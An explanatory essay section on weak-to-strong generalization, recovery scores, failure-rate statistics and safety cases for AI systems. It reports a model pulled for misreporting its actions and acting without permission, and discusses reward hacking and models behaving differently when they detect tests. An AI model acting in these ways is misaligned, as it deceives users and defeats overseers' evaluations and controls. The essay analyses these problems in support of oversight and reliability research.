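A reasonable middle position is to keep looking for failures without demanding proof that the student never fails. Sampling typical inputs estimates average performance, but learning about the worst cases requires searching for inputs on which the student goes wrong, as skillfully as an adversary or an optimizer would. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the searchers are good at finding failures they already know exist.

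### Improving the supervision as well

In its replication, EleutherAI found that results varied widely between tasks and model sizes. It therefore argues that people supervising a superhuman model would need some equivalent of a validation set with trustworthy labels. It does not regard weak-to-strong generalization as a complete solution.

A set of trustworthy labels can be useful long before it is large enough to certify near-perfect reliability. With 1,000 labels, a developer can usually tell a student that is wrong on 16% of items from one that is wrong on 22%, and so choose the better training method. But even a perfect score on those 1,000 items would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

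Scalable oversight is one possible source of better labels. In these methods, people get help with supervision, for example from models that criticize other models' answers or break a hard problem into parts that a person can judge. Burns and colleagues note that these methods typically rely on some special structure in the problem, such as answers that are easier to check than to produce. Weak-to-strong training does not require such structure, so they consider the two approaches complementary. Jan Leike, one of their co-authors, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues also favour combining them. Oversight would improve the labels, and the student would generalize correctly despite the remaining errors.

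If the ceiling error is 10% and PGR is 0.8, the formula for residual error implies that using oversight to halve the supervisor's error from 40% to 20% would lower the student's error from 16% to 12%. The gain could be larger in the random feature models, where the lowest loss the student can reach is roughly the square of the supervisor's loss. Neither improvement would remove the ceiling model's own errors.

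Oversight may contribute more to reliability by supplying a better judge. If people with good assistance notice 90% of failures where they used to notice 10%, a test of the same length with no observed failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate that is nine times lower. This only holds if the assistant and the student have different blind spots, which is doubtful if both come from the same family of models. Criticism may also change the mix of errors in the labels, since the mistakes that survive it could be mostly the persuasive ones, which reviewers are least likely to catch later.

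### Benchmark errors and dangerous failures

One objection to this comparison is that a wrong answer on a benchmark isn't a dangerous failure. A student model that misjudges the sentiment of a review harms nobody. Some answers are marked wrong only because the ground truth is wrong or the question is ambiguous. Other errors occur because the model lacks knowledge that more capable models may acquire. On this view, the danger is far smaller than a residual error of 16% suggests.

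The objection is correct but incomplete. If only one in 10,000 of the student's errors would be dangerous, a 16% error rate means about one dangerous failure in 60,000 decisions. By the same reasoning, a second student with an error rate of only 0.1% fails dangerously once in 2,000 decisions if half of its errors are dangerous. The second student's error rate on the benchmark is 160 times lower, but its rate of dangerous failures in use is about 30 times higher.

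Benchmarks can understate danger because they leave out the situations in which it arises. A model answering questions with fixed answers has no chance to exceed its permissions or misreport what it has done. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over problems of that kind. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model had regressed from its predecessor. It was less honest with users about its actions, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The newer model was therefore less reliable in these important respects, and an average score on question-answering tasks would not necessarily have revealed this.

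Nobody can convert a recovery score into a rate of dangerous failures without knowing what share of the errors is dangerous, and that share can differ between tasks and between students. The direct remedy is to define the dangerous failure first and count it separately. The right measure depends on how people use the system. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish, among other measures, the rate of failures over time, which suits a system in continuous control, from the probability of failure on demand, which suits an emergency shut-down system. A student that reviews code for back doors is closer to the shut-down system. The relevant measure is how often it passes code that contains a back door, while its accuracy on harmless code affects only how practical it is to use.

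### Where recovery scores would fit in a safety case

In aviation and nuclear power, developers combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes an organized, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition and stresses that the argument must be defensible. A benchmark score can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but the developer has to explain which claim it supports.

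An invented case for a weakly supervised code reviewer shows where a recovery score could help:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What PGR adds |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer misses at most one in 10,000 of the dangerous programs that experts can recognise | About 30,000 clean trials on such programs | Nothing beyond the trials |
| It does as well on programs too complex for experts | Tests with known flaws hidden in complex code, and experiments in which the supervisor misses flaws that the researchers know about | Some support, if the supervisor errs as people do |
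| A missed flaw would not cause irreversible harm | Restricted permissions, isolation and monitoring | Nothing |

PGR is relevant only to the second claim, which is also the hardest to support with other evidence. To use PGR to support that claim, the developer would still have to show that hidden flaws resemble natural ones and that the students in the experiments resemble the reviewer.

OpenAI began to set out its own requirements in September 2026, after several incidents with its agents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new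 complexity.

The guidelines cover training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They ask developers to clean up training data so that models do not earn rewards for exploiting flaws in a task, and to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They also call for sandboxes that developers repeatedly try to break, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Thezvi's outline also lists worst-case stress tests, written dissents and a full account of the remaining risks. He thinks the measures would be a large improvement, but doubts that all of them together would make a sufficient safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

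Tracking whether a model recognises a test matters for every calculation in this section, because the 3/n rule assumes that test items are a fair sample of use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, three million trials without a failure show only how it behaves when tested.

By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on isolation and trains frontier models without live internet access. It describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others should limit the damage. This is sensible when nobody can verify alignment to a high standard. Much of the case for safety then depends on the barriers around the model instead of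 the model's judgement, and the combined failure rate again depends on whether the layers fail together.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing, models of how components fail and arguments from good engineering practice raises the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not to ultra-high levels for complex software. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers should design systems so that validation is feasible, because formal verification is tractable only for designs suited to it. Developers of a finetuned language model choose the data and the training procedure, then have to discover what the model learned, so they do not design the model in that sense.

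### Results that would connect recovery to reliability

Burns and colleagues listed open questions whose answers would make their kind of experiment more informative about reliability, including whether researchers can estimate a student's error on new items without any labels. Researchers can already get a lower limit on error by comparing two students. If the students disagree on a share $d$ of yes-or-no items, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their average error is at least $d/2$. But showing that a student is reliable requires an upper limit, which disagreement doesn't provide. Two students that disagree on 2% of items have an average error of at least 1%, but they could also both be wrong on another 15%.

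A convincing method would also have to estimate those shared errors. Researchers could test it by committing to an estimate for each task before anyone looks at the ground truth. The tasks should include some that students do badly on, such as reward modelling, since a method that always predicts good results would look accurate on easy tasks. The estimates would have to be accurate for rare failures and for items the supervisor gets wrong, where no human label could correct them.

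Another question is whether scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with model size or compute, can predict a student's errors across many orders of magnitude. Developers already rely on similar inferences. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess model behaviour and validate its safeguards. Smaller runs can show how a model will behave in a larger one only if the behaviour carries over.

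For weak-to-strong training, researchers could fit a curve to pairs of small models, publish its predictions for much larger pairs, and then train those pairs to test the predictions. The curve should predict residual error, because PGR barely changes close to perfection. Existing results suggest that one curve will not fit every task, since recovery rose with student size on language tasks and fell in chess. Results from small models also may not carry over to larger ones, since the agents' method that did well on small models brought no detectable gain on Claude Sonnet 4. A good fit over the measured range isn't enough either. The line that Butler and Finelli drew through their six debugging results had a correlation of −0.91, yet the last repairs already lagged far behind the pace it predicted.

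High average scores are most likely to mislead under strong optimization and under human supervision. Researchers could test these conditions by optimizing assistants hard against a weakly supervised reward model, and by replacing the small supervisor model with equally accurate people. If the remaining errors stayed in the same places and at about the same rate in both tests, a score from the standard experiment would be much better evidence about a system supervised by people.

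The last requirement is an explanation good enough to make predictions. Burns and colleagues ask, for example, what makes a concept easy or hard to elicit. An adequate explanation would predict which tasks students will fail on and which kinds of input will cause the failures. Developers could then concentrate their limited expert judgement on those inputs, where they would learn more from a few hundred labels than from millions of trials on typical inputs.
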